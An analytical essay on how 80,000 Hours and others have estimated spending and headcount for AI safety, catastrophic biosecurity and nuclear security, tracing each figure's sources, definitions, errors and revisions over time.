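The ice cream claim is easy to repeat because it contains no number. But without a number or a year, readers can't update it as spending grows.

Ord's wording also varies. In the book, he compared spending on ice cream with spending on "ensuring that the technologies we develop do not destroy us". In a talk reported in NTI's *Risky Business*, he compared it with spending on "securing our long-term potential", and NTI introduced the comparison as a "stunning fact". The second phrase could include tracking asteroids, preventing natural pandemics and perhaps much ordinary education and science. The more of these one counts, the harder it is to keep the total below $60 billion. Ord almost certainly meant the same narrow category both times, but a listener who had not read the book could not have known that.

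## 80,000 Hours on AI risk: the changing figures in its profiles

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016. Its writers put annual spending on reducing those risks at about $9 million for 2017 and about $50 million for 2020, and in 2026 they gave an upper estimate of $1 billion. Their estimate of the number of people working to reduce the risks rose from fewer than 100 to about 1,100. The field grew, but the writers also changed what they counted, so the figures are a poor guide to how fast it grew.

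### The $9 million profile

Robert Wiblin wrote an early version of the profile in about 2017. He expected the world to spend $9 million that year on making machine intelligence safe, up from $3 million in 2015, and estimated that fewer than 100 people worked on the problem. He put the chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at 1% to 10%, and thought that doubling the effort would cut that risk by about 1% (for example, from 10% to 9.9%).

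Wiblin expected early progress to be quick because so few people had worked on the problem. But he wrote that technical research had a surplus of money and a shortage of researchers. Low spending there is a better argument for becoming a researcher than for donating, since new money may go unspent until a suitable candidate applies for a job. He still saw some funding gaps, mostly at groups that could not get academic grants, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

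### Where the $9 million came from

Wiblin almost certainly took his spending figures from Seb Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), because its totals for 2015 and 2017 match his after rounding. Farquhar published his count on the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that 80,000 Hours was then part of. AI Impacts, a non-profit that forecasts progress in AI, republished it the same month.

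| Kind of work ($ million) | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| Stated total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

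(The parts of the 2017 forecast add up to $9.06 million, slightly less than the stated total.)

Like 80,000 Hours, Farquhar counted only direct effort. His count for CEA covered organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machines far more intelligent than people. There were essentially two in 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and more than 50 by 2016. Where an organisation also did other things, Farquhar estimated the relevant share from its list of projects. He left out near-term AI policy and mainstream computer science on topics such as checking that software behaves as intended. He accepted that some of this research might prove relevant, but it was much harder to judge and to get budget figures for.

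He also tried to count money when people spent it rather than when a funder announced it. He assumed that researchers with grants from the Future of Life Institute spent none of the money in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. This helps explain why his total for 2015 is lower than that of GiveWell's survey, whose figures add up to about $4 million and include a year's share of those grants. The two estimates agree well for such a small and informal field if one excludes the grants from GiveWell's figures, which leaves about $2.2 million, and company research, which GiveWell did not count, from Farquhar's, which leaves about $2.6 million.

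The company figures are the weakest part of the count. Farquhar asked researchers how much time they and others spent on safety, and assumed a cost of $300,000 per researcher, including overheads and computing. At that rate, the $1.6 million for 2016 would cover just over five full-time researchers. Google DeepMind had three or four safety researchers at the end of 2016, but most had only just arrived, so the estimate may be a little high. Several researchers had also moved to companies from non-profits and universities, which Farquhar thought could raise the cost of the same person roughly tenfold, so part of the growth in spending came from the same people costing more.

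Wiblin's figure was a forecast that Farquhar called "a very loose guess". He had not asked the new research centres how fast they could hire, and he left out a centre that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was planning, as well as the Future of Life Institute's next round of grants. A chart in the same article gives $10.5 million for 2017, mostly because it adds $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, whose budget was not yet public. Wiblin's table of scores gives $10 million, while his text gives $9 million. The difference between $9 million and $10.5 million changes the score by only about a tenth of a point on the 80,000 Hours scale, but it would matter more to someone who used the forecast to measure growth.

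### The 2022 rewrite

Benjamin Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* replaced the early profile on 29 August 2022 and was much more detailed. Hilton put spending on reducing the worst risks from AI at around $50 million in 2020, more than five times the forecast for 2017, and wrote that companies and others had spent billions on making AI systems more powerful. He estimated that around 300 people worked directly on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI, about two thirds of them in technical research and the rest in strategy, policy or advocacy.

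Hilton's 90% confidence interval for the headcount ran from around 100 people to around 1,500. He relied on AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, and warned that it might miss some organisations, count some people twice or include people who had left. *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile* gives about 400 researchers, presumably from a later revision of the page. The change from 300 to 400 is small compared with the width of Hilton's interval.

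Readers were surprised that the number was so low. One asked how there could be only 300 people after the issue had been near the top of effective altruism's agenda for most of a decade. Another, who had met many people focused on AI, suspected that the definition was narrow. Hilton replied that he had been strict, leaving out the time he spent writing the profile, people still training for the field, and people who worked on AI ethics or on safety problems that did not threaten humanity's survival. He also thought the field had few senior people who could train newcomers, which would limit how quickly more funding could produce more researchers.

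Hilton was less sure whether to count the operations staff of a safety organisation, though he thought this mattered less than the errors in the data. But Wiblin had written that around half the staff of even a research organisation do other essential work, so leaving them out could halve the count. The spending figures don't have this problem, at least in Farquhar's count, because an organisation's budget pays for its accountants as well as its researchers.

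If returns are logarithmic, the rise from $9 million to $50 million should by itself have made an extra dollar less than a fifth as valuable. But the estimate of the risk rose too. Hilton put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI within 100 years at around 10%, the top of Wiblin's range for a "serious catastrophe", a broader category. If Wiblin's best guess was about 3%, the middle of his range on a logarithmic scale, then the risk estimate roughly tripled, and an extra dollar lost a little over 40% of its value instead of more than 80%. This is one reason AI could stay at the top of the list while becoming less neglected.

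### An old figure in use

The $50 million figure was already about two years old when Hilton published it. Farquhar's forecast for 2017 and Hilton's figure for 2020 imply that spending grew by about 77% a year. At that rate, a two-year-old figure is too low by a factor of about three.

*What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?* (Rockwell, 2023), posted on the EA Forum in June 2023, asked when AI safety ("AIS") would stop counting as a neglected field. One commenter, Linch, wrote that 80,000 Hours "currently" estimated spending at tens of millions of dollars. Eli Rose, who worked on a team at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, replied that the estimate was from 2020 and that spending had "really taken off since then". He added that readers could miss the estimate's age because 80,000 Hours had repeated it in its article on biological risks without giving the year.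 Other commenters added up grants and estimated spending in 2022 at $200 million to $300 million.

Linch calculated how much the error could matter, taking spending on the worst biological risks to be about $1 billion a year and assuming logarithmic returns. For someone who thinks AI is ten times as promising as biosecurity on scale and solvability combined, an extra dollar for AI is worth 200 times as much as one for biosecurity if AI safety gets $50 million, and 33 times as much if it gets $300 million. That person would favour AI in both cases. For someone who thinks the two fields are equally promising apart from their funding, the advantage falls from 20 times to about 3, and a person with a talent for biology might reasonably choose biosecurity.

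### From one profile to several

In 2025, 80,000 Hours rewrote its case for working on AI to focus on the danger of power-seeking systems. Longterm Wiki's *Risks from Power-Seeking AI Systems* summarises the argument that AI systems whose goals conflict with human values might gather power and resources until people permanently lose control of them. Hilton's earlier profile also covered deliberate harm and the chance that AI would worsen conflicts between countries. 80,000 Hours now lists extreme concentration of power, catastrophic misuse of AI and gradual disempowerment (a slow loss of human influence as AI takes over the economy) as separate problems.

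Dividing a problem into parts makes each part look more neglected than the whole, even if total spending doesn't fall. Hilton's 10% figure covers all existential risk from AI, so its scope no longer matches that of the spending figure, which covers only power-seeking systems.

The headcounts that 80,000 Hours published in 2026 depend heavily on which kinds of research are included. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, by co-founder Benjamin Todd, puts the number of people doing research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and control (preventing a disaster if they do not) at around 1,000. A note gives a more exact figure of about 1,100, from a 2025 analysis by Stephen McAleese, who counted about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 non-technical ones. If the non-technical researchers mostly study policy and strategy, the number working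 on alignment and control in the strict sense is closer to 600.

Todd writes that only tens of people work directly on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power. His note for this figure cites a table of historical incomes, apparently by mistake, so readers can't check it. Sulzhenko, in *What do I mean by AI Safety?*, quotes 80,000 Hours as estimating that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. The quotation comes from the web address that used to hold Hilton's profile, and probably from Qureshi (2026), *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems*. These figures and Hilton's 300 can all be right, since Todd's covers one risk, Hilton's covers one research field, and the few thousand covers every major risk from AI. Readers who took the difference between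 Hilton's figure and the few thousand as growth would be mistaken, because the larger figure uses a broader definition.

### Todd's upper estimates

A chart in Todd's article puts annual spending at $1.7 trillion on welfare in the United States, $100 billion on climate change, $10 billion on catastrophic pandemics and $1 billion on AI alignment and control. He describes the last three as order-of-magnitude estimates. He chose upper estimates for pandemics and AI "to be conservative", and says the true amounts could be a lot lower.

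An upper estimate is a cautious choice for arguing that few people work on a problem, because a lower real figure would only strengthen the argument. It is the wrong choice for measuring growth. The twentyfold increase from Hilton's $50 million to Todd's $1 billion about six years later is unreliable because it compares an ordinary estimate with a deliberately high one.

Todd also says that he counted only government and grant money. Taken literally, that excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which made up almost a quarter of Farquhar's forecast for 2017. The upper estimate, a round $1 billion, may be high enough to include that spending, but the article doesn't make this clear.

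Todd's claim that AI risks get under 1% of the investment in global health has a similar problem, because he gives no total for global health. If AI gets $1 billion, global health must get more than $100 billion, which is about half of all overseas aid. So the claim holds only if global health is defined broadly enough to include what poor countries spend on their own health systems, or if the figure for AI is lower. With $300 million for AI, $30 billion for global health would be enough. AI risk gets far less than global health on any of these figures, but the factor of 100 that Todd derives from the claim is less certain.

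### Dollars and people

| Version | Money per year | People | Comparison with AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2017 | $9 million (forecast for 2017) | Fewer than 100 | Over 100 times as much money |
| August 2022 | $50 million (2020) | About 300, later 400 | Billions of dollars; about 1,000 times as much in a later summary |
| 2026 article | Up to $1 billion | About 1,100 | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

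From the first version to the last, spending rose up to 110-fold, but headcount rose only about 11-fold or a little more. On the 80,000 Hours scoring scale, the rise in spending lowers the field's neglectedness score by about 4 points and the rise in headcount lowers it by about 2. So a writer who emphasises headcount makes AI safety look roughly ten times as neglected as one who emphasises spending. Todd's text relies mostly on headcount, while Wiblin gave both figures and based his score on spending.

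Some of the gap comes from Todd's upper estimate. The rest suggests that each person now costs much more. Wiblin's figures imply at least $90,000 per person, and Todd's imply up to about $900,000. That upper figure is three times what Farquhar assumed for a company researcher, including all overheads. Higher salaries, more computing and support staff not included in the headcount could all have contributed to the increase.

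Headcount is a sensible measure for a charity that advises people on careers. Its readers mostly offer labour, and paying existing researchers ten times as much would not leave fewer problems for new researchers to work on. But it counts a beginner the same as the leader of a large team, and it leaves out the computers they need. It is also little help to donors, because a field with few people may already have plenty of money, as Wiblin found.

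Todd also uses a headcount to estimate what one career might achieve. He finds it plausible that 10,000 determined people could lower the risk from AI by one percentage point, which would save 80 million lives on average, or 8,000 per person. But if returns are logarithmic and the whole reduction comes from the field growing from 1,100 people to 10,000, the first newcomer achieves about 3.7 times as much as the average newcomer, and the last about 0.4 times as much. Career changers who rely on an outdated headcount will therefore misjudge their likely impact, as will donors who rely on old spending figures.

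### Comparisons with capabilities spending

All three versions compare safety with the effort to make AI more powerful. Wiblin wrote that over 100 times as much money went to speeding up AI as to safety, which implies more than $900 million, given $9 million for safety. The later *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile* gives a ratio of about 1,000, or about $50 billion if safety got $50 million. Between the two estimates, safety spending grew more than fivefold, but spending on capabilities grew faster, so the field looked more neglected by this measure.

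Capabilities spending doesn't appear in the k/R rule. If safety and capabilities budgets both grow tenfold, the ratio between them stays the same, but an extra dollar for safety does a tenth as much good unless something else has changed. It may well have, since faster progress could make a catastrophe more likely, leave less time to prevent it or give safety researchers more systems to study. Those are good reasons to raise the estimates of scale or solvability, but an estimator who does so and also treats the ratio as evidence of neglect counts the same fact twice.

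The ratio also depends heavily on whether it measures money or people. Todd compares about 1,000 safety researchers with the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies invest in AI each year. His figures imply that capabilities get hundreds of times as much money as safety. He also writes that probably fewer than 10,000 researchers work on the most advanced AI systems, which is at most about nine for every person in McAleese's count. Much of the difference between the two ratios must be the cost of chips and data centres. Safety researchers need some of those too, but a company that buys more chips does not make an additional safety researcher more useful.

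The passage that Sulzhenko quotes instead compares the few thousand people working on AI risks with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization. Staff numbers are easier to picture than a ratio of budgets, but this comparison sets specialists on one problem against everyone who works for a large organization, including those who raise money or manage buildings.

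How much AI safety would have to grow before it stopped being neglected depends on the standard. In the discussion that Rockwell started, Jackson Wagner suggested the campaign against climate change as a standard. Governments would then spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI safety, and tens of thousands of people might work on strategy and laws alone. He thought that some people who called the field no longer neglected meant something much weaker, that it was no longer automatically the best choice for everyone. Under Linch's assumptions, AI safety and biosecurity would be equally good choices if AI safety received $10 billion a year, ten times Todd's upper estimate.

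## Biosecurity: from $130 billion to under $100 million

In a note to its 2026 article on ranking problems, 80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends about $130 billion a year on preventing and limiting disease outbreaks. Weighted by its relevance to catastrophic pandemics, that spending comes to between $1 billion and $10 billion. Spending on the work that seems most effective against the worst pandemics is "likely under $100m".

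The figures are compatible because each covers a different set of activities. But the middle one is a guess, and the largest comes from a quick calculation with a serious error.

### Lewis's adjusted $1 billion

Gregory Lewis, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* for 80,000 Hours in 2020. It covers only biological disasters that could threaten humanity's long-term future, with a rough threshold of 10% of the world's population dying. Lewis left out antibiotic resistance, even though it caused 100 million deaths over 35 years in one worst-case model. Humanity lived without antibiotics for most of its history, so he did not think losing them could end civilisation.

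Lewis put spending on biosecurity "in the billions per year", including about $3 billion that the US government planned to spend in 2019. He reduced the total to about $1 billion with a "guesstimated" quality adjustment and rated the field "somewhat neglected".

Lewis gave ordinary biosecurity work partial credit for three reasons. First, governments care at least a little about the long-term future. Second, a pandemic that threatened civilisation would also kill vast numbers of people now alive, which gives governments enough reason to prevent it. Third, many measures work at both scales, since a surveillance network that detects small outbreaks can also detect large ones. Lewis pictured each existing programme as an arrow, with its length showing the budget and its direction showing how well the programme is aimed at reducing the worst risks. Most arrows point roughly the right way, but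 few point straight at the target. 80,000 Hours explains in a note to *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, the profile's shorter successor, that most of the $1 billion comes from work that does not explicitly target catastrophic risks but is still unusually useful against them.

The $1 billion implies an average weight of a third if the total is the $3 billion American budget that Lewis cited, about 6% if it is the $17 billion that 80,000 Hours now gives for American biodefence in the same year, and under 1% if it is $130 billion. A larger total should have raised Lewis's guess if he reached it by taking a fraction of the total, but a broader definition of biosecurity would have made little difference if he was thinking of particular programmes that seemed relevant.

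In the 2026 article, Benjamin Todd also credits Lewis with the range of $1 billion to $10 billion. Todd doesn't explain the higher upper end there, and the current profile still has the original $1 billion. Todd may have read the guess as an order of magnitude, or Lewis may have changed his mind.

Lewis thought biosecurity could still be neglected despite billions in spending. He accepted that it was much less neglected than AI safety, which then got tens of millions of dollars a year, but he also considered what more money might achieve. The World Bank had estimated that spending $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion on joint work on human and animal health would make pandemic outbreaks 20% less likely, with an annual economic return of 14% to 49%. Lewis thought this was optimistic, but that at least some of the advantage was probably real. Such estimates are shaky, but unlike spending totals, they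 directly address the value of extra money.

### The forum count of $130 billion

The $130 billion comes from an estimate that a researcher made under contract for Open Philanthropy and posted on the EA Forum in April 2024. The researcher spent about 40 hours on it, roughly 34 of them adding up what foundations spend and only about three on rough calculations comparing that with all other spending.

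For the foundations, the researcher searched the web for terms such as "bioterrorism", "rapid vaccines" and "disease surveillance" together with words such as "grant" and "foundation", and listed more than 100 funders. The researcher then read annual reports and grant lists, set a low and a high estimate for each funder, and usually took the midpoint. The low estimates totaled about $780 million a year and the high ones $1.6 billion.

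Four organisations dominate the list: the Wellcome Trust (about $370 million), the Gates Foundation ($330 million), the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI, $180 million) and the Novo Nordisk Foundation ($110 million). The Gates Foundation also gives money to CEPI, which funds vaccine development, so adding the figures could count some money twice. The low estimate assumes complete overlap and the high one assumes none.

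As a check, the researcher used five methods to estimate all philanthropic giving to public health. The results differed more than sixfold, and 1% of their average was $1.3 billion. The researcher averaged this with the low estimate of $780 million to get the published figure of about $1 billion.

The 1% came from comparing government biosecurity budgets with health budgets in the United States and Britain. The average ratio was about 1.5%, which the researcher rounded down because most countries probably spend less. One percent of about $10 trillion in health spending gives $100 billion for governments. Philanthropy adds $1 billion. The remaining $29 billion or so is attributed to companies, universities and public-private partnerships, but that figure is mostly the total minus the other two.

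The researcher gave about a 70% chance that the figures were right to within a factor of two or three, given the definition of biosecurity. Allowing for doubt about the definition widened the margin to a factor of about five, with more room for error on the high side.

### The $88.2 billion request

The first version of the count put US government spending on biosecurity at $88.2 billion a year, about 90% of the total for all governments. A commenter pointed out that this figure came from a White House request for money to be available over five years. Spread evenly, that is $17.6 billion a year, and Congress might provide much less. The commenter suggested using a budget analysis by the Council on Strategic Risks, an American security institute. That analysis gave about $23 billion for 2023, including military programmes.

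The researcher agreed, and on 23 April 2024 replaced the $88.2 billion figure with $24.3 billion. The researcher also removed the claim that America dominates government spending and the conclusion that US policy was the clearest way to move large sums, but kept the total at $130 billion. The researcher acknowledged that the 1% ratio rested partly on the wrong American figure, and now described the $100 billion estimate for government spending as effectively an upper bound that might be twice the true amount or more.

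The researcher's own assumption that the United States accounts for about a third of government spending worldwide allows a rough correction. If other governments spend the same share of their budgets on biosecurity as the United States, the world total is three times $24.3 billion, or $73 billion. If they spend half that share, it is $49 billion. The lower figure seems more likely, since the researcher thought the United States spends more on biosecurity than most countries. Adding the other $30 billion, unchanged, gives a total of roughly $80 billion to $100 billion.

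This also avoids a second problem with the original method, which took 1% of the about $10 trillion the world spends on health. That total includes private insurance and patients' own payments. Governments pay only around 60% of it, so the method overstates their share even if the 1% is right.

The philanthropic figure is more reliable because it comes mostly from the foundations' own reports, but the check on it is weaker than it looked. The corrected government figures imply a ratio of about 0.5% to 0.7%, which would lower the $1.3 billion to between $650 million and $950 million. The bottom of that range is below the researcher's lowest estimate from the list of foundations. The close match in the original was partly luck, though the two methods still agree within a factor of about two.

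80,000 Hours still used the $130 billion figure in 2026. Its *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* presents the figure as one estimate from April 2024, but Todd's note gives it as what the world spent in 2024, without mentioning that the researcher had come to regard the government part as an upper bound. The error makes little difference to the field's neglectedness score on the 80,000 Hours scale. Replacing $130 billion with $80 billion raises the score by about 0.4 points, whereas counting only the narrowest category instead of all outbreak spending raises it by more than 6.

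### American biodefence since 2001

The United States publishes enough budget detail for a longer series, although the definitions change over time. Federal biodefence spending rose from about $700 million in 2001 to $4 billion in 2002, after someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007* cites another arms control group's analysis, which found more than $36 billion spent or allocated since 2001 and a proposed $8 billion for 2007. Only 2% of the money, about $100 million a year, went on stopping other countries and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons. Most of the rest paid for preparations to detect an attack or deal with its effects.

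80,000 Hours puts spending at $17 billion in 2019 and $27 billion in 2026, and describes this as modest growth. The increase is 59%, but American prices rose by somewhat more than a quarter over the period, so the real increase was about a quarter. If the $24.3 billion figure for 2023 covers the same programmes, most of that growth came by 2023, and spending has since risen only about as fast as prices.

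The older and newer profiles must cover different programmes, because the newer profile's figure for 2019 is nearly six times Lewis's $3 billion in the older one. Comparing Lewis's figure with the current $27 billion for 2026 therefore gives a misleading ninefold increase.

The growth to $27 billion also seems at first to conflict with reports of deep cuts. The Trump administration's budget request for fiscal year 2026 would have cut about $5.4 billion from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), more than half of its main budget. It would have cut the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which pays companies to develop emergency vaccines and drugs, by $361 million, or about 36%. Project BioShield, which buys the finished products, would have lost $100 million. Funding for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon agency whose work includes biological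 threats abroad, would have fallen from $858 million to $708 million.

Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts. The Congressional Research Service (2026) puts the CDC's enacted core budget for 2026 at $9.227 billion, only $21 million (0.2%) less than the year before. In its *Operating Plan for FY 2026* (2026), the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the health department's emergency agency, lists a final budget of $3.69 billion, 1.6% more than in the earlier year shown beside it. Accounts of the cuts can therefore describe the request accurately even when the enacted budget barely changes. The commenter on the forum count had also distinguished requested from actual spending, in that case for a large proposed increase.

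An enacted budget also gives only a partial picture of how much useful work is done. According to Leader's Edge (2025), a magazine for insurance brokers, federal biodefence bodies had more than $20 billion a year in 2024, but early in 2025 the administration began cutting or eliminating many of their programmes. Robert F. Kennedy Jr, the health secretary, withdrew $500 million from the development of mRNA vaccines against respiratory viruses. An opinion article in Infection Control Today (2026) cites a report that about a third ($2.2 billion) of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases' $6.6 billion budget supports work on biodefence and emerging diseases, and warns that this money appears to be at risk. Officials could move it to other infectious diseases without changing the institute's total budget.

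The dispute has continued into the next budget. ASPR requests $3.3 billion in its *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*, $355 million less than Congress enacted for 2026. It would again be a mistake for a forecast to treat this request as spending.

Official estimates of need are larger than any of these budgets. ASPR (2026) published a projection by the federal group that plans emergency vaccines and drugs, which estimated that $66.9 billion would be needed for 2025 to 2029. About half of that, $33.5 billion, would go unfunded if spending stayed at the level proposed for 2026. The planners ignored competing priorities, so the gap shows how much more money they could use, not whether the last billion would do much good. The estimate also covers both known threats and new pathogens, so the gap is not specific to engineered pandemics.

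### Donors who left

Private funding for the worst biological risks is small enough that losing a single donor matters. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the charitable funds linked to its founders collapsed with it. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a guide for philanthropists that draws on interviews from 2023, reports that this loss and the withdrawal of other funders removed "millions of dollars" from pandemic preparedness. The guide's interviewees thought governments were also losing interest at the time.

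Jason Matheny, who had led White House policy on technology and national security, told Founders Pledge that policymakers had "pandemic fatigue" and were tired of funding work on the subject. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, also described fatigue in government, and even less interest in threats bigger than COVID-19. Work on ordinary outbreaks did become somewhat more crowded, as the forum researcher noted that many foundations expanded their programmes after COVID-19, but the guide is about a different group of donors.

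In the forum count, only four funders were in the category for catastrophic risks. Together they gave about $43 million a year, of which Open Philanthropy gave $30 million. The researcher guessed that donors connected with effective altruism provided more than 80% of philanthropic money specifically for these risks. Losing a few million dollars would noticeably reduce the $43 million but barely change the $1 billion of biosecurity philanthropy.

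The evidence supports the claim that the private part of the field depends heavily on one funder, but Founders Pledge goes too far when it argues that philanthropists must act "because no one else has". The forum researcher thought that most money specifically for catastrophic biological risks probably came from governments, especially the American one. The 2026 federal budget, for instance, funds the development of a system that sequences genetic material to detect new pathogens, which is among the measures that specialists in the worst risks have asked for. Founders Pledge also raises money for this work through its own fund, which is a reason to look for outside support for its claim.

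### What each markdown removes

| Annual figure | What it covers | What it leaves out | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130 billion | All work worldwide against disease outbreaks | Most other health care; malaria and tuberculosis where possible | −0.2 |
| $27 billion | US biodefence, 2026 | Other countries | 1.1 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | All relevant work, weighted by its use against catastrophic pandemics | Most of the value of routine work | 4 to 2 |
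| $1 billion | Foundations' work against outbreaks | Governments and companies | 4 |
| Under $100 million | Work that seems most effective in the worst cases | Nearly all general preparedness | Above 6 |

The first reduction comes from counting spending on outbreaks separately from the rest of medicine. Hospitals treat pandemic victims, but they mostly treat other people, and including them would add trillions of dollars. The two are still hard to separate, because many foundations have a single programme for all infectious diseases. The forum researcher tended to count the whole programme, which might have inflated the philanthropic total by 20% to 30%.

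Todd next excludes spending on known threats that could not cause the worst kind of pandemic. His main example is anthrax. A 2021 congressional investigation found that nearly half the budget of America's emergency medical stockpile over the previous decade had been spent on one anthrax vaccine. Todd also discounts vaccine development for known diseases, because a new engineered pathogen might not respond to them.

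What remains includes a good deal of general research. In the forum count, the largest parts of the $1 billion in philanthropy are rapid vaccines ($309 million), disease surveillance ($205 million), research into how pathogens cause disease ($197 million), other treatments ($142 million) and antibiotic resistance ($114 million). Only $38 million, or about 4%, is in the category for catastrophic risks. (This is a little less than the $43 million above because the researcher scaled the breakdown to a lower total.)

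The breakdown is less precise than it looks, because the researcher assumed that each large funder divides its money equally among its priorities. The researcher also forgot to do the division at first, so a funder with five priorities was counted five times. Another commenter found the mistake and the researcher corrected it. The correction did not change the shares drastically, but it moved the figure for antibiotic resistance further from an outside estimate of $200 million to $230 million in philanthropic spending. The figure was about $140 million in the researcher's original check and $114 million in the corrected table. If a well-documented category can be off by half, there is little reason to trust the smaller ones beyond their order of magnitude.

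Todd does not show how he got "under $100m", but it is compatible with the forum count. If donors gave about $40 million and governments gave somewhat more, as the researcher suspected, the total would be a little over $80 million. That would still leave out some spending, such as the screening of DNA orders. The researcher could not find out who pays for it and guessed that the DNA companies do. Work to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons often appears in AI safety budgets, so a count of one field can miss it and a count of both can include it twice. The BWC's budget of about $2 million is too small to change the total much.

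Comparisons between fields are misleading when they mix levels from this table. In his main text, Todd compares $1.6 trillion of total climate finance with "probably under $10 billion" for worst-case pandemics, a ratio of more than 160, but he adjusted only the pandemic figure for relevance to the worst cases. Comparing total spending in both fields, with $130 billion for outbreaks, gives a ratio of about 12. Philanthropic spending is $6 billion to $10 billion for climate and $1 billion for pandemics, a ratio of 6 to 10. In the note, Todd claims only that pandemics are at least five times more neglected than climate change, which both of these like-for-like comparisons support.

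### Whether general preparedness should count

The main objection to the smallest figure is that general preparedness also helps in extreme cases. One commenter on the forum count argued that vaccine research and stronger health systems in poorer countries reduce catastrophic risks, so the lack of dedicated money was less striking than it seemed. 80,000 Hours partly agrees, accepting in its current profile that many of the best preparations for milder, more likely outbreaks also reduce the worst risks. Broad-spectrum vaccines and drugs would make a catastrophic attack harder to carry out, and a government that expected its weapon to fail would have less reason to build one.

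Giving general preparedness even a very small weight changes the total. If $100 million of targeted work counts in full and the $130 billion counts at 1%, the quality-adjusted total is $1.4 billion, close to Lewis's guess. Another $100 million of targeted work would then raise the total by 7%. An estimator who ignored general preparedness would treat that $100 million as doubling the field and overstate its effect about 14 times, unless they lowered solvability to match. General work would contribute less than targeted work only if its weight were below 0.1%.

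However, the calculation treats the two kinds of work as substitutes, which they may not be for some threats. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expects the best defences against engineered pandemics to come from physics and engineering, because someone who can design a pathogen may be able to make it evade vaccines and drugs, much as natural viruses evolve to escape immunity. A mask that filters the air works regardless of which virus is in it. If Esvelt is right, billions of dollars for vaccines still leave most of the opportunities in protective equipment open, and a donor should judge how neglected that work is by its own much smaller budget.

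The cost of such equipment suggests there is room for more money. Researchers at Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit, estimated that stockpiling reusable respirators for essential workers worldwide and maintaining them for 20 years would cost about $50 billion. That is $2.5 billion a year, at least 25 times what Todd thinks the most effective work now gets.

Mirror life is another case where general spending would probably have missed the danger. Mirror bacteria, which no one has made yet, would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms, and the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards creating mirror bacteria, warned that the bacteria could cause a global catastrophe. 80,000 Hours counts this warning among the biggest recent advances in reducing existential risk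 from pandemics, and notes that it was very different from conventional biosecurity.

Work on ordinary outbreaks and work on catastrophic ones overlap most in disease surveillance. A programme that sequences everything in a sewage sample might find a new flu strain or an engineered virus that spreads for years before anyone falls ill. The forum researcher could not divide surveillance spending between the two because most of the methods are the same. A project's value also depends on details that budgets don't show. For example, sewage monitoring may work badly against a hidden pandemic in a country with few treatment plants. The researcher therefore warned against using spending levels to judge which biosecurity projects are underfunded.

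Another commenter asked why Open Philanthropy wanted the total. It had given $191 million to biosecurity by February 2024, and the commenter thought it should by then have been estimating what each extra grant would achieve. That is a fair criticism of using the total to choose grants, but the total is more useful for a newcomer deciding whether to enter the field, or for someone deciding whether to fund new work or try to influence existing budgets.

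Lewis divided possible efforts into adding to conventional biosecurity as it stands, steering it towards catastrophic risks, and doing separate work that the existing field does not cover. He ranked steering first because the field already had so much money and expertise to redirect. On the figures here, moving 0.1% of the $130 billion towards the worst risks would more than double the money for targeted work.

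## Nuclear security: $30 million or several billion

Private donors give about $30 million a year to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Governments spend billions on programmes related to that risk, but nobody has carefully added up the total. In 2024, Benjamin Todd and Vasco Grilo disagreed on the EA Forum about the effect of the field's largest donor leaving. Todd thought the departure had opened a serious funding gap. Grilo replied that all nuclear philanthropy came to little more than 1% of total spending. Their arithmetic was sound, but Todd counted only philanthropic funding, whereas Grilo also counted government spending.

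### The two 80,000 Hours profiles

In its older profile of nuclear security, 80,000 Hours estimated that the world spent at least $10 billion a year on preventing nuclear war. In a footnote, it reduced this to between $1 billion and $10 billion, because much of the money went on "protecting just one country, or giving one country an advantage over another". It also discounted non-proliferation efforts that would do nothing to prevent the worst case, a war with hundreds of warheads. Even after these reductions, it considered the issue less neglected than most of its other priorities.

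In *Nuclear weapons*, the 2024 replacement published by 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Hilton also guesses that governments spend about $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk, but he counts it as only $1 billion after adjusting for quality. The field therefore looks up to ten times as neglected as before, although the estimate of actual spending hardly changed. He calls the problem "very neglected", probably less so than AI risk but more so than climate change or global health.

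He lists several public budgets that bear on the risk:

| Body | Annual budget |
|---|---|
| National Nuclear Security Administration: non-proliferation, emergency response and counterterrorism | $2.5 billion |
| Defense Threat Reduction Agency | About $1 billion |
| International Atomic Energy Agency: safety, security and verification | About €200 million |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization | About $125 million |
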